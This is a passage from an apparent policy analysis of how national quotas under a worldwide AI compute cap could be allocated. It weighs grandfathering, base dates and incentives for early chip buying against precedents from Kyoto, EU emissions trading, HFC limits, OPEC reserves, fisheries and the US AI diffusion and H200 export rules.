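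Earlier base dates change the quotas more. Epoch AI finds that the five big American owners had 63% of the world's compute in early 2024, eight points less than at the end of 2025. In January 2020 China had slightly more tracked AI computing capacity than the United States, according to figures from the Federal Reserve (2026), which treats its Chinese data as lower bounds. The same formula with a 2020 base date would therefore give the two countries roughly equal quotas, which Washington would never agree to.

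Negotiators often deal with this kind of problem by averaging several years. Averaging holdings would help little here, because if the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, the last of three year-end figures makes up more than 70% of their sum. Averaging each country's percentage share would work better, since every year would count equally.

### Past emissions as a baseline: Kyoto and the EU

The best-known limits based on past use come from climate policy. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol gave each industrialised country an emissions budget for 2008 to 2012. The budget was five times the country's 1990 emissions, multiplied by a negotiated percentage: 92% for the European Community, 93% for the United States, 94% for Japan, 100% for Russia and 108% for Australia.

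Governments had already used 1990 as the reference year in the UN climate convention of 1992, and many had compiled emissions figures for it. Starting from each country's own emissions also let delegates negotiate over a few percentage points instead of arguing about how much of the atmosphere each nation deserved. But the date favored the EU, because part of its cut had already happened: East German industry had collapsed after reunification, and British power stations had switched from coal to gas. Several former communist countries got permission to use earlier years, when their industrial output had been higher.

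Russia and Ukraine kept 1990 as the base year for their Kyoto Protocol emissions budgets. By the late 1990s their emissions had fallen by more than a third as their economies shrank, so their budgets were far above anything they were likely to emit. Critics called this surplus "hot air". Across all countries, unused allowances for 2008–2012 came to more than 10 billion tonnes, about twice the EU's annual emissions. Ukraine and some eastern European states sold part of theirs, which let the buyers emit more although the sellers had made no extra effort to cut emissions.

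The Kyoto Protocol set no emissions limits for developing countries. A 1990 baseline would have held India to what it emitted when it was much poorer, and negotiators avoided that dispute by exempting it. The US Senate objected to the exemption, and the United States never ratified the protocol. This compromise would be even harder under a worldwide compute cap, because the total would have no limit if some countries had no quotas.

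The Kyoto Protocol counted emissions by territory, the equivalent of counting chips by location. Environmental accountants can also assign emissions to the country whose people consume the goods, which resembles counting chips by use. Kulionis, Froemelt and Pfister (2021) calculate Switzerland's footprint both ways in *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water*.

The EU's emissions trading scheme, which began in 2005, applied past-use baselines to about 11,000 power stations and factories. In its first phase, up to 2007, governments had to give away at least 95% of the allowances, and they mostly did so according to past emissions. Free allowances made the scheme acceptable to industries that could have blocked it. But few governments had verified data for individual plants, so they relied heavily on figures from the companies, which had a strong incentive to overstate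 their emissions. Governments then added generous growth forecasts.

The first verified emissions figures, published in spring 2006, were about 4% below the number of allowances for 2005. Some of the difference reflected real cuts, but much of it was over-allocation. The price of an allowance fell from about €30 to less than half that within weeks. In 2007 it approached zero because companies could not carry allowances over into the next phase. Electricity companies charged their customers for the market value of allowances they had received free. From 2013 the EU made most power companies buy their allowances at auction and gave free ones to industry according to efficiency benchmarks.

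The same 4% error in a compute treaty would be 800,000 H100e under the example cap, as much as the EU's whole quota. It would loosen the overall limit if governments set national quotas first and then added them up. The EU's first cap was in effect such a sum, so every inflated baseline raised it. If negotiators fix C first and then divide it, an exaggerated claim only moves quota between countries. Suppose China declared 4 million H100e instead of 2 million and everyone else told the truth. China's quota would rise to 3.6 million and the American one would fall from 14.4 million to 13.1 million. A fixed cap therefore gives each country a motive, which European governments largely lacked, to check the others' claims.

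### The practical case for grandfathering

Basing quotas on existing chips adds fairly little work, because under any formula countries would have to declare their chips and let inspectors check them to show that they were within their quotas. Sales, customs and ownership estimates already exist, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. That is enough to begin talks, but the dataset leaves out more than half of the compute, so countries would need the declarations and inspections to set the quotas.

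When the cap equals the stock, grandfathering is also the only formula under which nobody has to move or destroy hardware. It therefore requires the least from the governments that could prevent a deal. No other formula leaves the United States with 72%, and a treaty without the United States would leave most of the world's AI compute uncapped. Kulionis and colleagues include a version of this idea, which they call sovereignty, among the principles used to divide environmental limits, alongside equality, capability and responsibility. Whether existing possession creates any moral claim is a separate dispute.

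"Least" here means compared with what countries hold today. Governments will also compare a quota with what they expect to have without a treaty, and on that measure the United States gives up more than China, because its share has been rising and a freeze would stop the rise. China's prospects look poorer. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, a figure that could drop to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. A guaranteed 10% might look like a good offer to Chinese leaders if they believed this forecast, but they probably expect their industry to do better, and accepting the quota would mean giving up the chance of a larger share.

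The 150 or more countries without advanced AI data centres have the least reason to join, since their quotas would be at or near zero. They could not block a deal between the big holders, but they could stay outside it and offer sites to anyone who wanted to build beyond the cap. Members would then have to use export controls to keep chips out of those countries, and such controls failed to keep about 660,000 H100-equivalents out of China.

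## Buying chips early to gain a larger quota

A rule that divides the cap according to existing holdings gives governments a reason to buy chips before the base date. The extra chips raise a country's quota for as long as the treaty lasts, even if nobody there needed the computing power.

### What one more chip is worth

Suppose a country has h of the world's H chips, both counted in H100e, so its share is s = h ÷ H. It buys x more, and factories make x more to supply it. Its share rises by

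(h + x) ÷ (H + x) − h ÷ H = x × (1 − s) ÷ (H + x).

For a single chip, the gain in share is almost exactly (1 − s) ÷ H. The factor 1 − s appears because each purchase also adds to the world total, which dilutes the buyer's existing share, and a larger share is diluted more. China, with 10%, therefore gains 0.90 ÷ H per chip, about three times as much as the United States, which has 72% and gains 0.28 ÷ H.

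The table shows what happens if one group buys an extra million H100e and the others buy nothing. The stock starts at 20 million H100e, and the cap stays at that level. At $30,000 per H100e, roughly the 2025 price of an H100, the purchase costs about $30 billion.

| Buyer | Share before (%) | Share after (%) | Quota gained (H100e) | Cost per H100e of quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 73.3 | 267,000 | $112,500 |
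| China | 10 | 14.3 | 857,000 | $35,000 |
| European Union | 4 | 8.6 | 914,000 | $32,800 |
| India | 1 | 5.7 | 943,000 | $31,800 |
| Rest of the world | 13 | 17.1 | 829,000 | $36,200 |

The last column overstates the real cost, because the chips also do useful work. On the other hand, the deal may never happen. Let p be the price of a chip, u what it would earn in ordinary use, and π the probability of a deal. Let v be the value of being allowed to run one more H100e under the cap, after paying for replacements as chips wear out. If the cap binds, an extra chip is worth something under the treaty only so far as it raises the quota. Buying then pays when

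(1 − π) × u + π × v × (1 − s) × C ÷ H > p.

A chip that costs $30,000 and would earn $25,000 is not worth buying for its work alone. If v is $100,000, the chance of a deal is 20% and the cap equals the stock, the left side is $20,000 + $18,000 = $38,000 for China and $20,000 + $5,600 = $25,600 for the United States. Only China's total exceeds the chip's price, so China should buy it and the United States should not. China should buy whenever the chance of a deal is above about 8%.

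These values are invented, and v is the hardest to guess. If v were $200,000, the United States would also gain from buying once the chance of a deal passed 16%. With a stock of 50 million and a cap of 20 million, each chip adds 60% less quota, and China's threshold rises from 8% to about 45% if v stays at $100,000. But v would probably rise, because a stricter cap makes every permitted chip more valuable.

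Companies buy most AI chips, but the quota would go to the state. A government that wanted more quota would therefore have to buy chips itself, subsidise companies' purchases, or promise companies part of the quota their purchases earned. In the example, a company that expected to earn nothing from the chip under a treaty would need a subsidy of $10,000. That is small by the standards of strategic spending, and the government could easily present it as ordinary industrial policy.

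### If every country buys

China's extra million would reduce the American quota from 14.4 million H100e to 13.7 million. To get back to 72%, the United States would have to buy about 2.6 million H100e for $77 billion, compared with China's $30 billion. China would still end up with 12.7%, at the expense of countries that had bought no extra chips, which would then have a reason to buy some too.

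If every country increased its holdings by half, their shares would not change. The world would have 30 million H100e instead of 20 million, and the extra chips would have cost $300 billion. If negotiators kept the cap at 20 million, they would then have to ask owners to switch off a third of their chips. If they instead set the cap at the stock on the base date, the early buying would have raised the cap by half.

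This assumes that factories can make the extra chips. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so in the short run one country's extra chip may be one that another country fails to get. The world stock then stays the same, and the buyer gains 1 ÷ H per chip, whatever its share. China loses its advantage over the United States, and much of the money goes to chipmakers through higher prices. The United States could also block chip sales to China, as it often has. Countries with small shares and access to American chips, such as India and the Gulf states, may therefore be better placed than China to act on the incentive.

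### Storing supply before a restriction

Buyers may stockpile chips before a treaty only because they expect them to become scarce, so a surge of buying doesn't prove that they want a larger quota. To tell the two motives apart, analysts can check whether the purchases fall in the period that determines the quotas.

The EU's limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that warm the climate, offer an unusually clean test of early buying. *Regulation (EU) No 517/2014*, adopted in April 2014, limited the quantity of HFCs that producers and importers could sell from January 2015. Bulk imports reached 122,781 tonnes in 2014, just over 90% more than in 2013, according to the European Environment Agency's *Fluorinated greenhouse gases 2014* (2015). The amount of gas that companies put on the market, weighted by its effect on the climate, rose by 61%, an increase equal to more than seven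 months of sales at the 2013 rate.

Imports in 2014 could not raise any company's quota, because the regulation based the first quotas on each company's average sales in 2009 to 2012 and later ones on sales from January 2015 onwards. The agency attributes much of the surge to stockpiling, and notes that companies new to the market had a particular reason to import early because they would receive only small quotas. It adds that some companies may have learned only that year that they had to report their imports, so the true rise may have been somewhat smaller.

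The declines in 2015 are also consistent with stockpiling. Bulk imports of fluorinated gases fell 40% that year and HFC supply fell 29%, as Cooling Post's *HFC supply within the EU drops by 29%* reported. The stockpile probably also explains why refrigerant prices did not rise as many in the industry had predicted, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *EU: huge stockpiling of HFCs*.

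For compute, the equivalent risk depends on what the treaty limits. A cap on yearly additions would resemble the EU's limit on HFC sales, because chips bought the year before it took effect would escape it, and a rush to buy would be almost certain. A cap on the total stock would count stored chips too, so storing them would gain nothing unless the owner could hide them.

Chinese companies have already stockpiled supplies ahead of American export controls, even with no global quota expected. The controls on chipmaking equipment date from 2019 and those on AI chips from 2022, with further tightening in 2023, 2024 and 2025 (Egan, 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*). In August 2023, two months before that year's tightening, the press reported that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion of that was for some 100,000 A800 processors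 (roughly 32,000 H100e) due the same year. In the first three months of 2025, just before Washington began requiring licences for Nvidia's H20, Chinese companies reportedly ordered at least $16 billion of H20s.

The buying extended to memory and chipmaking equipment. Chinese customers reportedly provided about 30% of Samsung's revenue from high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, in the first half of 2024. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China that December. China's share of system sales at ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, shortly before new Dutch licensing rules took full effect. ASML attributed much of the rise to older orders, which it could fill because other customers had postponed theirs.

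Finished chips from these purchases would count towards China's holdings on a base date, whatever the reason for buying them, but memory and chipmaking machines would not. A country with large stocks of both could use them to make chips while negotiators argued about the date, and other countries would get no warning if the treaty counted only finished chips.

### Raising a baseline

Some Chinese companies accelerated construction of HFC plants so that they could produce during the base period and compete for larger quotas. The Kigali Amendment, a 2016 agreement to reduce HFCs worldwide, required China to freeze its HFCs in 2024 at a level based partly on 2020 to 2022. Companies therefore had more than three years' notice of the base period. In 2019 they added capacity for 80,000 tonnes a year of one common refrigerant, 60,000 of a second and 30,000 of a third, according to CCR's *A transformation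 from the second generation to the third generation* (2020). They also knew quotas were valuable, because prices had risen sharply when China imposed them on the previous generation of refrigerants.

China's HFC consumption in 2023 was only 85% of its baseline, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants*, so consumption could rise even after the freeze. The baseline was this high partly because of early building and partly because the formula for developing countries adds an allowance for the older refrigerants that HFCs replaced.

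Oil is the more famous and more disputed case. OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, introduced production quotas in 1982. Between 1984 and 1988, five Gulf members raised their reported reserves by a total of 237 billion barrels. Ali Hussain, a former OPEC researcher, lists the increases in Oil & Gas Journal's *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data* (2005): 26 billion barrels in Kuwait, 64 billion in the United Arab Emirates, 34 billion in Iran, 28 billion in Iraq and 85 billion in Saudi Arabia. No significant new fields accounted for them, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Estimated Oil Reserves, Selected OPEC Countries, 1980-1991*, which dates some of the increases differently.

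The reported oil reserves look suspiciously similar. According to Resilience's *Further Reflections on Middle East Reserves*, from a group that expected world oil production to peak early, Kuwait announced 92 billion barrels in 1987. The next year Abu Dhabi reported 92 billion, Iran 93 billion and Iraq a round 100 billion. The article argues that these three were matching Kuwait to secure comparable quotas.

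Writers disagree about whether reserves ever affected quotas. Hussain says that they partly determined quotas at the time. Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's challenge* (2003) agrees that countries raised their reserve figures in anticipation of a quota system, but says the system they expected was never adopted. In 1986 members considered eight criteria, including reserves, population, production capacity and past output, but could not agree on a formula. The quotas they settled on in 1993 were compromises based on past production. MEES's *New Study Focuses on Implicit Criteria for Quota Allocation* (1988) likewise reports that the search for a "scientific" formula had failed over how to weight the criteria.

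Later statistical work doesn't settle the matter. Al‐Osaimy and Yahyai (2003), in *The importance of weighted variables to OPEC's production quota allocation*, estimated how much weight each factor carried in the quotas from 1982 to 2001 and found that the weights changed with the period studied. So if larger reserves did earn a larger quota, the rate probably varied. The quotas may not have been worth much, since Colgan's *The Emperor Has No Clothes* finds that OPEC has had little or no effect on its members' production. Some of the reserve revisions may also have been overdue, because the foreign companies that ran the fields before nationalisation tended to report reserves cautiously.

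Still, a government had reason to raise its reserve figure if it believed reserves might count toward its quota, and doing so cost nothing. Later figures are hard to explain by geology alone. Kuwait's reported reserves stayed at exactly 96.5 billion barrels from 1991 to 2002, although it pumped nearly 7.8 billion barrels in that time. In 2010, when other OPEC members expected to press Iraq to accept a quota again, Iraq raised its estimate from 115 billion to 143 billion barrels. Iran raised its own from 138 billion to 150 billion within days, as Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's reserves reflect politics* noted.

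Governments can inflate reserves and GDP figures on paper, but chips are more like fish, which have to be physically obtained. Fisheries managers usually divide new individual quotas according to past catches, so boat owners who expect quotas may keep fishing at a loss to build up a record. Countries can do the same. Iceland's mackerel catch rose from about 4,000 tonnes in 2006 to more than 110,000 in 2008, while it sought a recognised share of the north-east Atlantic stock. Negotiators from the EU and Norway objected, but mackerel had moved into Icelandic waters as the sea warmed, so Iceland had good reason to fish for them even if the catch did nothing for its claim.

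A build-up of chips before a treaty would be just as hard to interpret. The world's stock is more than doubling every year, so almost any purchase has a plausible commercial explanation. Rules that require negotiators to prove a bad motive would therefore fail, so a workable defence has to apply to all late purchases.

### Defences, and what they cost latecomers

The simplest defence is to base quotas on the chips each country held at a past date. If negotiators met in December 2026 and chose 31 December 2025, chips bought during the talks would not add to any country's quota. Alaska's halibut fishery used this approach when it introduced individual quotas in 1995, basing them on each owner's five best years of catch between 1984 and 1990.

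Counting only chips held by a past date also penalizes countries that were building for ordinary reasons. A country might have 200,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and then open a site with 1.1 million, the size of the one planned at Jamnagar in India. Without credit for the site, it would get 1% of the cap, or 200,000 H100e. With credit, it would get 6.2%, or 1.2 million. An earlier date would exclude more speculative buying, but also more ordinary building. The world's stock of chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so the chips that existed two years ago amount to less than a tenth of today's stock.

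Those excluded by a past cutoff date may also challenge it. On the US West Coast, managers of the trawl fishery announced in November 2003 that later catches might not count towards quotas, but the quota system only began in 2011. Companies that had increased their fishing in the meantime sued, and a federal court ruled that the fisheries agency had not justified ignoring the later years. The agency reconsidered and kept the original allocation. Governments excluded from a compute quota could refuse to sign the agreement instead of suing.

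Averaging each country's share over several years reduces the gain from buying chips late in that period. If China bought its extra million H100e in the last of three years, its average share would rise by 1.4 percentage points instead of 4.3, and each H100e of quota would cost it about $105,000 instead of $35,000. But chips last, so a million bought in the first year would count in all three, and countries with several years' warning could still profit by buying early. Averaging also penalises countries whose share grew for reasons other than gaining quota. A country whose share was 1% for two years and 4% in the third would get 2%, and would have to give up half its chips even if the cap equalled the world's existing stock.

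Negotiators could instead give late purchases partial credit, but the discount would have to be severe to deter speculation. Suppose chips less than a year old count for half. About 70% of the world's chips are that new, so the discount also reduces the total used to calculate shares, to 65% of the actual stock. A late chip then adds 0.5 ÷ 0.65, or 77%, as much quota as it would without the discount. To remove nine-tenths of the incentive, late chips would have to count for about 3% of their real capacity, which is nearly the same as using a past date. Half credit would do little to deter speculation, but would still reduce the share of a country that had bought all its chips in the past year by 23%.

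Independent production and customs records can expose false claims about chips that do not exist or were bought later than stated. Comparing the exporting and importing countries' records is useful, as the mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures showed in the case of smuggled servers. Records cannot stop a government from buying real chips to gain quota, but they make it possible to enforce a rule that counts only chips held on a past date.

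OPEC and its allies are now trying something similar. Outside consultants are to assess the production capacity of most members, and the results will set the baselines for 2027. MyJoyOnline reports that one American firm would assess 19 of the 22 countries, and that Saudi Arabia's energy minister said the system would reward those who invest in production. That reward suits a group that wants more capacity, but a compute treaty would be meant to avoid it. The new baselines were due in 2025, but disagreements about the process, including the outside assessments, delayed them by two years, according to Argus, an energy news and pricing agency. Iran, which is under sanctions, will instead be assessed on its average output from August to October 2026, Argus also reports. Announcing a base period in advance gives a country a strong incentive to pump as much as it can in those months.

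Audits burden latecomers, though less than the other defences do. A country with a few recently built data centres may lack the paperwork that an established industry has, and a two-year delay would be disastrous when the stock of chips more than doubles each year.

A freeze on deliveries during the talks would stop countries from storing chips or buying them to gain quota. It would have to come suddenly, because buyers would use any notice to rush their purchases. Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants* reports that China froze new capacity for five common HFCs on 1 January 2022, four days after the government issued a circular. The freeze came two years before the treaty required it, but too late to affect the plants that companies had built in 2019. The EU, by contrast, gave importers more than eight months between adopting its regulation and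 applying it.

Freezing chip deliveries would be far more expensive. If shipments grow as assumed earlier, a six-month freeze would hold back more than 25 million H100e, over half the present stock. Manufacturers would have to store the chips, stop production, or both. The United States would lose the most chips, but countries with empty new data centres would be hit hardest in proportion and would enter the treaty with their share stuck at its old level. A freeze of a few weeks, to let inspectors complete a count, is more realistic than one that lasts as long as the negotiations.

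On balance, basing quotas on the chips each country held at a past date is the most cost-effective way to deter early buying, provided that negotiators agree on the date before they discuss anything else. If they leave it until the end, governments will guess which dates are still possible and buy chips accordingly.

### Updating the baseline

The obvious way to help latecomers is to recalculate the quotas once their data centres are running. The EU recalculates its HFC quotas every three years so that, according to the European Commission, companies can continue their activities. But every year after the treaty begins would then be part of the base period for a later quota.

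*On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances* (Böhringer and Lange, working paper 2003, journal article 2005) analyses this problem for emissions. In its model, companies know that their decisions in one period may affect their free allowances in the next. If the system is small and open, so that companies take the price of allowances as given, the best rule for the second period ignores what each company did in the first. A rule that based allowances on past emissions would give companies an extra reason to emit, because emissions today would bring them free allowances later.

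Basing allowances on past emissions is less of a problem in closed systems, where the price adjusts to a fixed total. They find that the best rule in such systems may give out allowances in proportion to earlier emissions, though not to earlier output. Everyone then earns the same bonus per tonne, and the allowance price can rise to offset it while the cap keeps total emissions fixed.

A compute treaty would fit the closed case only after the cap was in force, and only if countries could trade quotas. There is no cap before the base date, so the bonus increases the world's total number of chips. If countries could not trade quotas afterwards, those below their quotas would buy chips they did not need, for fear of a smaller quota at the next review. Updating quotas every three years would then let latecomers gain larger quotas, but it would also push the world's holdings up to the cap and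 keep them there.

Quotas that are never updated can become outdated. OPEC left its 1993 quotas in place for almost ten years, and by the end they no longer matched what members could produce. In 2002, output was almost 2 million barrels a day above the ceiling of 21.7 million. A treaty could instead set aside part of the cap for latecomers and divide it by population or another measure that buying chips does not change. If a tenth of the cap were reserved, India's quota in the worked example would rise from 200,000 H100e to about 536,000. The other nine-tenths would still depend on holdings, so it would need a base date that prevents countries from buying chips early to gain a larger quota.

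## Equal allotments per country: US chip export rules of 2025 and 2026

If every country gets the same quota, buying chips early gains nothing. The rule needs no data on chips, population or output, only a list of members:

qᵢ = C ÷ N,

where N is the number of countries in the agreement. The table uses the 193 members of the United Nations and the example cap of 20 million H100e, which gives each country about 104,000 H100e.

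| Group | Countries | Share (%) | Quota (million H100e) | Holdings (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 14.4 |
| China | 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| European Union | 27 | 14.0 | 2.80 | 0.8 |
| India | 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Rest of the world | 163 | 84.5 | 16.89 | 2.6 |

The United States would lose more than 99% of its compute, China 95% and even India about half. Since more than 150 countries have no data centres suited to advanced AI, over three-quarters of the cap would at first go unused unless countries could rent out their quotas. Tuvalu, which has roughly 10,000 people, would have about ten H100e per resident to rent out.

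The main dispute would be over who counts as a member. If the EU joined as one member, its quota would fall from 2.8 million H100e to about 120,000. Taiwan, which packages nearly all advanced AI chips, is not in the UN and would get nothing unless the treaty named it.

In January 2025 the United States set equal chip allotments for most countries, but no government has proposed dividing the world's compute this way.

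### Three tiers of countries

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) a week before President Biden left office. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) ranked the framework among the administration's most ambitious acts of economic and technological policy. The framework required a licence for exports of advanced AI chips to every country, including chips that foreign factories make with American technology. What a buyer could get depended on the country.

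Eighteen allies had no ceiling: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The bureau said it chose countries whose governments had measures against diversion, meaning the passing on of chips to forbidden buyers, and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served interests shared with the United States. The list left out 17 of the 27 EU members, including Poland, Portugal and Malta.

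At the other extreme, the bureau continued to presume that it would refuse licences for Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran.

All other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), each received the same allotment of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so this came to about 50,000 H100e. The allotment covered only chips installed since the start of 2025, and chips that broke or left the country stopped counting. Once a country reached its limit, the bureau would refuse further licences.

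A government could raise its limit by up to 100% if it gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips. According to the White House summary of the rule, such arrangements would align the country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. The archived text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) shows that the bureau's list of countries that had given assurances was empty when the rule came out.

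| Limit for middle-tier countries | Million TPP | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Country allotment, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 50,000 |
| Country allotment with government assurances | up to 1,580 | 100,000 |
| Approved national company in one country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Approved national company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |
| Small orders by one buyer, per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |

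### India and Malta

India and Malta each had an allotment of 50,000 H100e, although India has about 2,700 times as many people. That was one H100e for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 11 in Malta. Malta's allotment per person was more than twice the compute per person that the United States had at the end of 2025.

Malta would have struggled to use its allotment of 50,000 H100s. With servers and cooling, they need around 70 megawatts, roughly a fifth of the country's average electricity demand. In India, the planned Jamnagar site alone is equivalent to 22 national allotments.

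The allotments for 120 countries added up to 6 million H100e, a generous total given that all countries other than the United States and China, including the exempt allies, held about 3.6 million at the end of 2025. Most governments would never have come near their limit. The limit mattered to a few countries with large building plans, such as India, Malaysia and the Gulf states, which could not use what Malta or Tuvalu left over.

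### The larger quotas were for companies

The country allotment covered only ordinary licences. A company that met strict security standards could apply for approved status, which came with a separate allowance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that an approved company's chips no longer counted against the host country's allotment.

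"National" approval was open to companies from any country outside the embargoed group. Each approved company could install up to 40,000 H100e per country in early 2025, rising in steps to 320,000 in 2027. Several companies could hold approval in the same country. The bureau set the steps to keep each company about a year behind the clusters the bureau expected the most advanced models to need. Under these limits, Reliance, the company behind Jamnagar, could have built less than a third of the site on its own approval.

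Companies based in the United States or an exempt ally could get "universal" approval, which let them build in any country outside the embargoed group. They had to keep at least 75% of their compute in the United States and the exempt countries, and could place no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States.

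These percentages allowed far more compute than the country allotments did. American companies owned at least 14.8 million H100e at the end of 2025. If all of them had held universal approval, they could have placed about 1 million H100e in India, 21 times India's allotment, and 3.7 million across the middle tier. Most of the compute in a middle-tier country could therefore have belonged to American companies, which are accountable to the US government.

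Small orders were exempt too. A buyer could import up to about 1,700 H100e a year without a licence, and the White House said these orders would not count against national caps. Thirty such buyers could import as much in one year as their country's allotment for all three years. India has many more universities, hospitals and companies that might place such orders than Malta does, so the exemption made the system somewhat less unequal per person.

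### A fixed number in a growing world

The country allotment stayed at 50,000 H100e for three years while the world's stock multiplied. If the stock starts at H₀ and grows g-fold a year, a fixed amount K equals a share of K ÷ (H₀ × gᵗ) after t years. The table shows how this share shrinks, with the stock after 2025 extrapolated from sales growth of 26% a quarter.

| Date | World stock (million H100e) | Country allotment (% of stock) | Approved national company's ceiling (% of stock) |
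|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 6.7 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| End of 2025 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| End of 2026 | 53 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| End of 2027 | 137 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

By the end of the period, a country's allotment would have been worth about a twentieth of its starting value. The company ceiling rose eightfold and would have roughly kept its share until the end of 2026. The bureau planned to review allotments annually for the years after 2027, but countries had no right to an increase.

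Under a treaty, this would happen only if negotiators fixed quotas as amounts instead of percentages and then raised the cap.

### Why the drafters wanted limits, and who objected

The bureau justified the rule on security grounds, arguing that every export creates some risk of theft or diversion, even to an ally, and that Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. Worldwide licensing would let the government see where chips went. The country allotment was large enough for buyers to develop models short of the most advanced ones. The bureau also wanted to make the approval scheme attractive, and kept the allotment small enough to do so. The White House also wanted to keep the training of the most advanced models "at home" and to have the world's AI run on American technology.

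A uniform number suits these aims reasonably well, because a cluster of 50,000 H100s is equally dangerous whatever the country's population, if the concern is what someone could train on it. A treaty that divides a scarce resource has a different purpose, so the bureau's argument does not support equal allotments there.

European officials and American technology companies quickly objected to the rule. Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and complained that the rule treated some member states differently from others. The Polish government also protested. Nvidia's Ned Finkle called the rule a regulatory morass drafted in secret. Ken Glueck of Oracle argued that it would give Chinese competitors much of the world market. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted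 the security standards but wanted the numerical caps removed. He warned that countries such as Poland, India, Israel and Switzerland would doubt whether they could rely on American supply and would turn to China.

The companies had money at stake and overstated the threat of lost markets, since China had few advanced chips to export in 2025. Smith's point about reliability was stronger, because a data centre takes years to plan and the bureau had set no figures beyond 2027.

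On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Within days, Reuters reported a preliminary deal that would let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, ten times the total the rule had allotted it over three years.

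The allotments, the only national compute quotas a government has ever issued, remained in the published regulations for more than a year after officials stopped applying them. In June 2026 the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still contained the allotment of 790 million TPP. In late August CustomsMobile, a site that copies the regulations, still had instructions for exporters to countries with an allotment.

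### Half of American sales: the H200 rule

In January 2026 the United States tried a different kind of limit, this time for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of refusal for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Officials would instead judge each application on its merits, provided that exporters met a list of conditions. One of them limited volume:

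total TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 0.5 × total TPP sold to customers in the United States.

Both totals cover the same model of chip, from its American launch to the date of the application. If American customers have bought a million H200s, China may have up to 500,000. If they buy another 200,000, China's limit rises by 100,000.

This rule sets China's allotment as a ratio to American purchases rather than as a share of a total. It caps neither the world's compute nor America's, and both countries could double their purchases without breaching it. China's allotment also depends on which chips American customers buy. When they move to newer chips above the rule's performance limit, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, China's H200 allotment stops rising and it gets none of the newer chips. China could therefore receive its full allotment, half the American volume of each permitted chip,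 and still fall further behind in total compute.

A treaty could apply the same ratio to all chips under a fixed cap. If the rest of the world kept its 18%, the United States and China would divide the remaining 82% two to one. The United States would get 54.7%, or 10.9 million H100e, and China 27.3%, or 5.5 million. That is more than China would get from any of the four measures in the worked examples, so China might welcome the American rule's ratio if it covered all chips. Plan A's ratio is slightly more favorable to China, at 0.57 instead of 0.5, but both countries' shares are smaller because others get 45%.

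As written, it set a maximum and did not guarantee any sales. Exporters had to show that sales to China would not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that exports to China from other countries still faced a presumption of refusal, and that a separate order put a 25% duty on certain advanced chips entering the United States. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), this routed chips through the United States so that the government could collect the duty. In a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, justified allowing the sales on commercial grounds,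 saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

### What reached China

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US approved licences to export more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to records released by a House committee and reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records list all of the chips as approved but not shipped. If the volume limit applied to all of them, American customers must have bought at least 1.76 million comparable chips. Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

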